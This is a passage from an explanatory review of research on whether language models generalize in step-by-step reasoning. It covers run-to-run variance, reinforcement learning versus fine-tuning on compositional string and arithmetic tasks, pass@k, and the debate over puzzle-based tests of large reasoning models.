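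*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that fine-tuning on long chains of thought first lowered accuracy outside the training domain, then raised it above the original model's level. A short training run would have shown only the drop.

In-distribution accuracy can't show which models generalize better when they all score nearly the same. On COGS, the sentence-translation task used to study type diversity, *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) found that almost all models scored above 99 percent on ordinary validation sentences but ranged from 10 to 70 percent on the generalization test.

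Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score would solve this problem but inflate the result, because the same test would be used to select and evaluate the model. Researchers can instead choose the checkpoint using a separate set of out-of-distribution problems, or publish the full curve of test scores over training.

### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a run's random starting parameters and usually the order of its examples, so two runs with otherwise identical settings can differ in both. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier synthetic experiments in which every run exceeded 99 percent in-distribution accuracy, while out-of-distribution accuracy in the most variable case ranged from near 0 to over 90 percent. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found large differences on 100-digit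 addition between ten runs, some of which were nearly perfect.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the DataAlchemy researchers, studied such differences with far more runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high and a low group. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct output. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore does not explain the split.

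They found the same pattern on a grammar task whose training questions fit two rules, much like DataAlchemy's new-composition data. Of 80 six-layer models, most followed the correct rule on every test question, while some followed the other rule and scored 0. The average score over a few such runs might not match any single model's score.

The main probes use far fewer runs:

| Probe | Training | Runs behind the main results |
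|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (DataAlchemy) | 10 passes | Average of three |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 100 to 200 passes, until training loss levels off | Average of five |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 100,000 steps | One, with further runs as a check |
| Pengmei and colleagues | Up to 200,000 steps | An average, number not stated |

Puduppully and colleagues trained two models with the same recipe. The models got 98.8 and 99.1 percent right on problems with 15 operations, but 58.0 and 47.3 percent on problems with 23, so the researchers treat ten-point differences at that length as noise. Some measures were more stable, such as the share of right answers with valid traces, which was 68 percent in both runs.

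DataAlchemy's average of 0.01 percent means that all three runs failed, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each run had the same independent chance of success, three failures alone would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 63 percent. The version with the operations swapped also failed, which lowers that limit to 39 percent, and Zhao and colleagues report similar failures across many model sizes.

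The results with reversal are less certain. The average of 9.19 percent could come from three models with similar scores, or from two that always substituted the familiar operation and scored about 3.8 percent each, plus a third that scored 20 percent. Publishing the score of each run would show which is true.

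## Does reinforcement learning change the results?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it previously used only one at a time, and to solve longer problems than any in its training data. It does so mainly when the practice problems require combining operations and the model already solves a few of them. Several studies found little or no gain when one of these conditions was missing.

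Most of the probes so far train a model to imitate fixed traces. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding the models' own attempts, so failures seen after imitation training may not occur in those models.

### Imitation and reward

In the form of RL that most of these studies use, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, they get the same score, so the rewards don't make any of them more or less probable. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts gets at least one right on 56 percent of problems, compared with 1.6 percent for a model that succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts.

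Rejection fine-tuning lies between imitation and RL. The model generates its own attempts, as in RL, but then learns only by imitating the correct ones.

RL might not have fixed the failure of DataAlchemy's model in the new-composition test. The model had presumably mastered its three training pairs, so RL training on them would have given it full reward every time and changed little. Training on the withheld pair would have helped only if some attempts happened to apply the right second operation. Supervised fine-tuning fixed the failure with about 69 examples, but those examples contained the correct chains.

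### What pass@1 and pass@128 measure

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a pass@1 of 1 percent on a problem has a pass@128 of about 72 percent. If training raises pass@1 on a problem from 5 to 50 percent, pass@128 stays near 100 percent. Researchers therefore often treat a rise in pass@1 alone as a sign that the model has become more reliable at something it could already do, and a rise in pass@128 as a sign that it can do something new.

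Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, review a dispute that depends on this distinction. Yue and colleagues had found that RL-trained models beat their base models at pass@1, but that the advantage at pass@k shrank as k grew. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Other studies, which used synthetic tasks that the base model could hardly solve, found large gains from RL.

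The measure is less reliable when the answer is a small number, because 128 guesses may well include the right one. Checking the written steps too removes most of this problem.

### From one string function to several

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a task much like DataAlchemy's. They wrote 25 string functions, such as sorting the characters, removing the vowels or appending the reversed string, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16".

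The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. Given a function's code, the model generated ten worked solutions to each of 50,000 one-function problems. The researchers dropped the problems it always got right, kept the correct solutions to the others, and deleted the code from the prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, about 116,000, so that it had to learn what each function name meant without seeing the code.

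In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and received a reward if its final string was right. The researchers split the functions into two sets, one for this training and one for testing.

| Second-stage training | Two functions in a row | Three functions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
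| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% |

After reinforcement learning (RL) on single functions, the model solved about 90 percent of one-function problems but could not combine the functions. RL on pairs of functions raised accuracy on problems with four functions in a row from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

The 64 percent result is the clearest evidence that the model learned to combine functions, because the tested functions had never appeared in a combination during either stage. The results for three and four functions are harder to interpret because those problems are also longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills with the ability to handle longer problems.

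Accuracy fell faster as the number of functions grew than it would have if errors were independent. With independent errors, 64 percent accuracy on pairs would mean 80 percent per function, 51 percent on three functions and 41 percent on four. One likely reason for the faster drop is that some functions lengthen the string. For example, one function encloses each character in double angle brackets, which turns a seven-letter word into 35 characters for the next function to process.

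Some problems are also easier than their number of functions suggests. The function that reverses word order and the one that removes non-letters have no effect on a single word made of letters. Several others are duplicates, including two that rotate a string and two that repeat it. This probably raises all the scores a little, but it cannot explain the gap between RL and rejection fine-tuning, because the test was the same for both models.

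Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the failures on three-function problems. Before RL on pairs of functions, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, for instance by explaining only one function, and over 35 percent misread how the functions were nested. After this training, no response ignored the composition, and 55 percent of responses followed the right plan but misapplied a function.

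These failures resemble those of DataAlchemy's models. Fine-tuning on 116,000 one-function solutions may have taught the model to apply one function and stop. Llama must have seen many nested function calls in its original training, so RL may have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would show how much of this ability it already had.

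A plausible explanation for the difference between the two second-stage methods is that they treat responses that skip a function differently. RL makes such a response less probable whenever it gives the wrong answer, while rejection fine-tuning only discards it. If the response happens to give the right answer, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the mistake. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

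Practicing on pairs of string functions also helped on the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17 percent of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35 percent. A model with the same RL but no Countdown training failed completely. The model therefore learned something more general than how to combine these string functions, though that could be as simple as continuing to work after the first step.

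Extra attempts narrowed the pass@k gap between the models before and after RL on one- and two-function problems, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the harder five-function problems, the gap widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

### Arithmetic with known pretraining

Llama's original training data are unknown, so Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that the model had already been trained on similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic.

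Each problem turns a graph of dependent quantities into a story about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. For example, a city has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. The model has to work out that there are 8 schools without being told that the total is the sum of the three kinds.

Another program turns the model's solution back into a graph and checks each quantity's value and which earlier quantities it came from. Unnecessary steps carry no penalty, but a solution counts as correct only if it includes every required step and gets those steps and the final answer right. A high pass@128 therefore can't come from guessing the final answer.

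Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran RL separately on four ranges, with about 200,000 problems in each.

| Operations in RL problems | Position relative to pretraining | What happened to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Inside the range | Leveled off |
| 9 to 12 | Across the upper limit | Rose substantially |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond it | Rose substantially |
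| 17 to 20 | Far beyond it | Leveled off |

(The paper's list of training data gives the easiest range as 8 to 10.)

On familiar problems, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems was used for training. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations always improved pass@128, and the largest gain from well-chosen training problems was 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved even with 128 attempts. Neither pretraining nor this round of RL included such problems, so these gains are good evidence that RL can extend the length of reasoning a model can handle.

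Practice at 11 to 14 operations was the most useful because the base model usually failed on these problems but sometimes succeeded, so groups of attempts contained both successes and failures for RL to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call this range of difficulty the "edge of competence" and recommend choosing problems that the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. They also suggest repeating the selection as the model improves, because problems that were once too hard will enter this range.

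The benefit of RL also depended on pretraining. When a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the harder end of the range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With more of these harder problems in pretraining, the final results were better still, but RL accounted for less of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also compared RL with further next-token training on worked solutions of about the same lengths, using the same amount of computation for each. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the best pass@1 came from spending 80 percent of the computation on worked solutions and 20 percent on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split did better. Combining the methods beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems, although RL alone had the highest pass@128 there when the budget was large. Training on worked solutions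 was therefore useful for problems close to the new training data, while RL contributed more on problems further from it. Atom-Task showed that training on worked solutions can also extend the length of problems a model can solve without RL.

### A new story context

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a skill learned in one kind of story carries over to another. The pretraining data included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only 2. They varied the share of school problems, then ran RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

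When school problems made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL did not teach the model to solve longer ones. When they made up 1 percent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model had never seen a long school problem before RL, so it must have combined its knowledge of school stories with methods it had learned from zoo problems.

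The 1 percent matters because RL needs some correct attempts to reward. A model that can't read or write a basic step about schools will fail on every long school problem, so no group of attempts contains a success to learn from. But 1 percent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens of practice with two-operation problems, which is a lot. The threshold may depend on that amount rather than on the percentage, so 1 percent may not be enough for other models or subjects.

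Even when simple school problems made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, RL with few or no school problems produced little transfer. When school problems made up 10 percent of the RL data, pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 points, but larger shares added little.

The length of the early examples also mattered. When the 0.1 percent of school problems in pretraining covered all lengths from 2 to 20 operations, RL on zoo problems alone still improved the model's performance on school problems.

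### Rewarding the steps

A reward for the final answer alone also reinforces wrong steps that happen to lead to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a mixed reward:

R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (step score)

The step score measures how many of the required steps are correct. With α = 0.2, pass@1 on the longer problems improved by 4 to 5 points compared with rewarding answers alone. A stricter reward, which gave credit for the answer only if every step was right, also helped.

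The test required correct steps as well as a right answer, so the new reward was closer to what the researchers measured. Part of the gain could come from the model reaching fewer right answers through wrong steps, rather than getting more answers right. The result still supports rewarding correct steps where a program can check them, which is easy for generated arithmetic but much harder for most real problems.

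### Where reinforcement learning did not help

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report a result they describe as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. They used arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 10 = 6. Each prompt gives the numbers new labels, such as "e10" for 7, to make the base model's knowledge of ordinary arithmetic less useful.

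In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it is given the result and must find the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with 2 to 5 steps, using solutions that worked forward from the start, backward from the end, or a random mixture of the two. The table gives accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

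| Solutions in fine-tuning | Before RL | After RL on 2 to 5 steps | After RL on 6 to 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

During RL, the model that had seen both methods learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, a kind of choice that most string probes don't test. But the model trained only on forward solutions did not learn to work backward. It got 10.7 percent of inversion problems right before RL and 11.0 percent after.

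The researchers then joined several short problems so that each answer fed into the next, and ran RL on chains of three to five parts. RL improved accuracy substantially when the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but produced no improvement when the data contained only separate problems, even though the model could solve the parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL does not teach composition from scratch.

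In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. They used programs to generate problems that each required one skill, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 1,000 problems covering two skills separately. The model improved greatly on each skill, but in almost every case it failed to generalize to problems that required both.

These combinations require more than applying one skill after another. In one example, the training problems involve finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. This factor has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials and looking for a match would miss it. The solver has to know, or work out, that polynomials also have common divisors. Sun and colleagues intended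 the test to require this sort of integration, but a model that fails it may still be able to carry out two known operations in a row.

### Comparing the designs

Kong and colleagues used Yuan and colleagues' string functions but fine-tuned the model on three-function chains before RL. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with 300 steps of RL on either single functions or three-function chains, and tested both on new four-function chains.

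| Study | Combinations in fine-tuning | RL practice | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Three functions | Near 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two functions | Three functions | 5% before, about 30% after |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |
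| Kong and colleagues | Three functions | Single functions | Four functions | 4.8% before, 14.8% after |
| Kong and colleagues | Three functions | Three functions | Four functions | 4.8% before, 42.6% after |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Separate skills | Two skills integrated | Little gain |

OMEGA conflicts less with Yuan and colleagues' results than it appears to. Its models trained only on separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues' string models also failed after training only on single functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that OMEGA's training gave the model no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* likewise recommends training on multi-step problems with checkable answers rather than on isolated skills.

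The conflict with *Select and Improve* is harder to explain, since RL there did include combinations. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues' model only had to go from one function to two, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to go from separate problems to chains of at least three parts, and earned no reward unless it got the whole chain right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was also much smaller and had eight attempts per problem instead of 16. If its attempts almost always failed, RL had little to reinforce. Running RL on two-part chains first would test this explanation.

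*Compositional Self-Improvement* supports the explanation with results on chains of four string functions. RL applied directly to these chains stayed below 3 percent accuracy. After supervised training on composed examples, a model scored about 40 percent, and RL raised this to about 50 percent. When the chains used only functions that preserve a string's length, RL raised accuracy from 48 to 61 percent. RL without the supervised stage did not catch up even with twice as many training tokens.

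Other findings fit this pattern less well. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL on six separate programming skills, which involved simulating moving and rotating objects, carried over to combinations of them. The paper suggests that a program can often join two simulations without new reasoning. The same models remained near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution. By contrast, Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that supervised fine-tuning created the ability to combine operations and that RL preserved it without extending it to greater depth. In their program-writing task, a handful of examples that did not allow shortcuts were enough to create this ability, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

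Unknown pretraining could explain part of the variation among existing models, but it does not explain all of RL's success. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a transformer whose pretraining, on short chains of symbol replacements, was fully known. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model at first and then stalled, much as it did with the string functions.

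### Reusable modules

Kong and colleagues explain the benefit of RL by treating skills, which are local operations, and routing mechanisms, which select the earlier results to use, as separate modules. In a three-step problem, for example, routing determines whether the last step uses only the first result or combines the first and second.

They argue that worked examples supply the modules but leave them entangled, because each skill appears in only a few contexts. DataAlchemy's new-composition data are an extreme case, since one operation always followed the other. In RL, the model tries variations and is rewarded for those that work, so it can learn which parts of a familiar solution belong together and which can be used separately. Their theorem guarantees success on a new combination only if training has included compatible versions of every local connection it needs. This is a form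 of coverage, so the theory does not predict that RL can succeed without coverage.

The experiments support the idea that models need to practice skills within chains. When the researchers removed a third of the functions from the RL data but kept them in the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell on chains containing those functions. Adding the missing functions back individually did little for longer chains, but adding chains that contained them largely restored performance. The same was true of a missing routing mechanism, though in that case shorter chains helped more than longer ones.

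The supervised data also mattered. When fine-tuning covered every function, accuracy on new three-function chains rose from 22 percent before RL to 55 percent after it. When fine-tuning left out four functions, accuracy rose from 15 to 36 percent, even though RL included every function in both cases.

Performance on new chains was best when fine-tuning and RL used entirely different combinations, and worst when all the RL combinations had already appeared in fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues attribute this to exploration. But two sets with no overlap usually contain more distinct combinations, so better coverage could explain some of the advantage. Training a supervised model on the same combined set would help separate the two explanations.

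### Why easy problems matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* analyzes how a reward for the final answer alone can produce a step-by-step method. The model is given two separate chains of n points, with an arrow from each point to the next, and a starting point on one chain. It has to name the last point on that chain. It can write other points along the way, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

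Following the arrows is the efficient solution, but a model could also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth on the right chain until it reached the end. The reward alone therefore does not determine which method the model learns.

In the first result, a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end of the chain. The proof also requires the rest to start far from the end, although the experiments suggest this is unnecessary. The model then learns to follow the arrows in a time that grows roughly as n², and this method works from any starting point. In the second result, every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, and the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

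A simplified example shows why. Suppose the model moves forward at every step but has a 10 percent chance each time of jumping to the other chain. After two steps, it is on the right chain 82 percent of the time. If the chance of jumping falls to 9 percent, this rises to 83.6 percent, a difference that training can detect. After 50 steps, the model is on the right chain almost exactly half the time, and the same improvement raises its chance of reward by less than 0.002 percentage points. The model therefore learns to take good steps from problems near the end of the chain, and can then repeat those steps on longer problems.

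The theory applies to a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, which already has a slight preference for moving forward. To test the idea more broadly, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL on systems of arithmetic equations:

| Difficulty of RL problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked much better than training only on problems as hard as the test problems. The benefit remained in a further experiment with the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems held constant. Still, 52.9 percent is far from the near-total failure to learn that the theorem predicts for its own task.

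The theorem also overstates how well training on easy problems generalizes. It guarantees success on long chains even if all the training problems start within a few steps of the end. In the arithmetic experiments, training only on very simple problems failed to generalize to hard ones. Similarly, in *Select and Improve*, RL on problems of 2 to 5 steps did little for longer problems unless the model could improve by choosing between two methods.

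## What do these probes show about large reasoning models?

The probes show that narrow training can make a model fail at simple step-by-step work, but they are weak evidence about how large reasoning models handle unfamiliar problems. Large reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, are language models trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They differ from DataAlchemy's default model in size, breadth of training data and how they learned to write their steps. Applying the DataAlchemy results to them requires assuming that these differences don't matter much.

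Zhao and colleagues made this assumption in August 2025, before they had tested any existing model, when they wrote that their principles were "extensible to large-scale pre-trained models". The 2026 version repeats the claim and supports it with experiments on larger models and on existing ones. Neither set of experiments uses reinforcement learning, although that method has taught other models to combine string functions.

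### Larger models trained on the same strings

The August text compared models of different sizes only on how quickly they learned an unseen operation from new examples. The 2026 version covers six GPT-style and six LLaMA-style models, from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and tests them on shifts in task, length and format. At every size, accuracy fell as the tests moved away from the training data. Larger models did better on familiar and nearly familiar problems, but this advantage shrank as the shift grew. They also tended to keep writing fluent traces even when their answers were wrong.

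The largest models have almost 50,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. But even the 3-billion-parameter models were trained only on letter strings and operation labels. In the new-composition data, [F1] always follows an initial [F2], and adding parameters does not change that. If poor coverage caused the failure, we would expect models of every size to fail.

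Commercial developers usually increase training data along with model size. This experiment increased only the size, so it can't show what broader data would do.

### Does fine-tuning measure reasoning or replace it?

The experiments with existing models bring in broad pretraining. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on DataAlchemy and measured how often the full chain was right:

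| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequence | 100% | 100% |
| New composition | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Partly unseen or unseen operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

Both models also failed on most prompts with added noise. The researchers conclude that the failures of their small models also occur in large reasoning models.

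The one-step result suggests instead that extensive practice in one narrow format may have replaced the models' usual way of working through a problem. Both models carried out the first operation correctly in every familiar two-step chain, yet they got no one-step problems right. They had the necessary skill but could no longer use it outside the two-step format. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats.

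Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Qwen3-4B still handled much longer chains after Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on at most 5,000 Atom-Task examples, although the amount of fine-tuning is only one of several differences between the two experiments.

LLaMA's 8.52 percent is low, but too high for pure copying. A model that always substituted the familiar operation would be right on about 0.006 percent of strings, so LLaMA must have applied the correct operation to tens of thousands of them. The reported standard deviation is 0.00, and separately fine-tuned models would be unlikely to agree so closely at 8.52 percent. The deviation therefore probably describes repeated outputs from one fine-tuned model, and another fine-tuning run might score quite differently.

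An obvious check is to give the same problems to the models without fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues report that untuned models answered at random. We can learn little about reasoning from this result if the prompt does not explain the labels, because nobody could work out what [F1] means from A P P L [F1] [F2] alone. A fairer test would define both operations in plain English, or show worked examples of three pairs, and then ask for the fourth. If an untuned model passed and the fine-tuned one failed, the fine-tuning would be responsible for the failure.

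Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran the closest test of this kind in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, with no extra training. One task was to reverse a list, which is DataAlchemy's third operation. Another was to repeatedly multiply the current number by one given number and add another. Accuracy depended strongly on length, and for most tasks one formula described the decline well.

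The formula assumes that small errors in the model's attention accumulate until they push the output toward a wrong token. It has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which an error can push the output. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. A model can therefore go from near-perfect to mostly wrong without any change in its method.

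The good fit does not prove that this is the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli fit both numbers separately for each model and task, and a version with different assumptions about how errors accumulate fit about equally well. The formula also failed completely in one case. The experiments still show that, when the prompt explains the task, large models can carry out chains of simple operations without the abrupt failure at two steps seen in the DataAlchemy experiments after fine-tuning. They don't show whether those chains were out-of-distribution, since the models' training data are unknown.

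### Goedecke's objections

Goedecke, a software engineer who wrote about the August version, doubts that DataAlchemy tests reasoning at all. In his view, reasoning involves choosing between options, and applying [F1] and then [F2] is only computation. The traces of real reasoning models are full of phrases such as "wait, what if we tried", which mark a change of direction, but DataAlchemy's traces have no place for such changes. He adds that reasoning probably requires human language, because a model needs language to express doubt and propose an alternative.

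The 2026 version partly concedes this objection in its caveat about the richness of natural language, but its new operation, reversal, still leaves the model nothing to choose. The objection weakens conclusions that could be drawn from success on the task more than those drawn from failure. Most reasoning includes some computation, and a model that can't carry out a two-step plan will often fail at problems where it must also find the plan. But large reasoning models can correct a wrong step, so failures in a format that doesn't allow correction may not carry over to them.

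Goedecke also argues that the models are too small. He gives the model's size as about 600,000 parameters (the default is 68,000) and points out that developers did not manage to build reasoning models on systems as large as GPT-3.5. The added size comparison and the fine-tuned models answer the narrow objection that the failure would disappear in a billion-parameter model, but not the broader one, because none of the tested models combined large size, varied training and freedom to explore.

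Finally, he objects that Zhao and colleagues call the models' reasoning a mirage without comparing it to human reasoning. People also rely on familiar templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and struggle outside their own fields. The 2026 version added more models but no human participants. A human comparison could support either side. Someone who had learned to rotate and shift letters would probably have no trouble shifting them twice, which would make the models' failure more striking. But people would presumably also fail on the partly unseen or unseen operations.

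Goedecke suggests that papers which call AI reasoning fake should either assess human reasoning or define real reasoning precisely. The published abstract by Zhao and colleagues comes slightly closer to this. It presents the work as explaining when chain-of-thought reasoning succeeds or fails, while the August abstract began from the suspicion that such reasoning is "more superficial than it appears". Both versions include the phrase "brittle mirage".

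### Puzzles for finished models

Researchers can test large, already trained reasoning models directly instead of extrapolating from small ones. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles of adjustable size. They controlled the test problems as closely as DataAlchemy does, but they did not control the training data.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

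The tested models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, with and without long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

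These puzzles let the models try different solutions, a freedom that Goedecke finds missing in DataAlchemy. On simple puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. At medium difficulty, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution and often stayed with an early mistake.

### Output limits and accumulated errors

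*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes much of the collapse to the test's design. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so each added disk roughly doubles the list of moves. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also stopped deliberately, writing that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long.

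The output token limit is real, but it does not explain the collapse in accuracy. Accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 for eight disks. Deliberate shortening does not explain these wrong moves, because a model that only stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list.

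Accumulated errors are a better explanation. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts, which is the rate we would expect from a model that gets each move right 99.33 percent of the time. The table shows the success rates that this accuracy, and a slightly higher one, would produce with other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | All moves right at 99.33% per move | All moves right at 99.9% per move |
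|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

R1's success rate reached zero at nine disks. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent would fail all 25 attempts about 47 percent of the time, so this zero does not require any sudden change in the model. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) criticizes the original study for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

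Shojaee and colleagues reply that random sampling did not cause the errors, since R1 still collapsed at a temperature of zero, where it always chooses the most probable token. But the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated attempts at this setting should be nearly identical and add little to a single trial. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks with a temperature of zero and at 30 with ordinary sampling, so the point of collapse is not a fixed limit on what the model can do.

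A constant error rate does not explain everything either. With a constant error rate, the number of disks should not affect how soon the first mistake comes, but Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. Similarly, longer problems in Atom-Task had a higher error rate per step.

### Short puzzles and impossible ones

Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by small errors. With three pairs of people, the shortest solution takes only 11 crossings, yet most models failed. If errors were independent, a model would have to get each step wrong about 24 percent of the time to fail on 95 percent of 11-step solutions. Models also failed on Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves. These results support Shojaee and colleagues most strongly, because output limits don't affect such short solutions.

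The original study marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to five pairs or fewer and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs.

A Spanish team repeated the study using only solvable puzzles. The Decoder reports that models then reliably solved even large River Crossing puzzles but still struggled with some of moderate difficulty. Large puzzles can be easy if the boat holds four people. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Twenty pairs need 37 crossings, but the model only has to find this one simple pattern.

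The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what sequence models can learn on these four puzzles depends on how many actions are available, how local each move is, and how quickly solutions lengthen. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training data matter too. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, perhaps because larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web. Like the explanation for DataAlchemy's failures, this one depends on what the training data covered, which outsiders can't check without access to the data.

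### Tools

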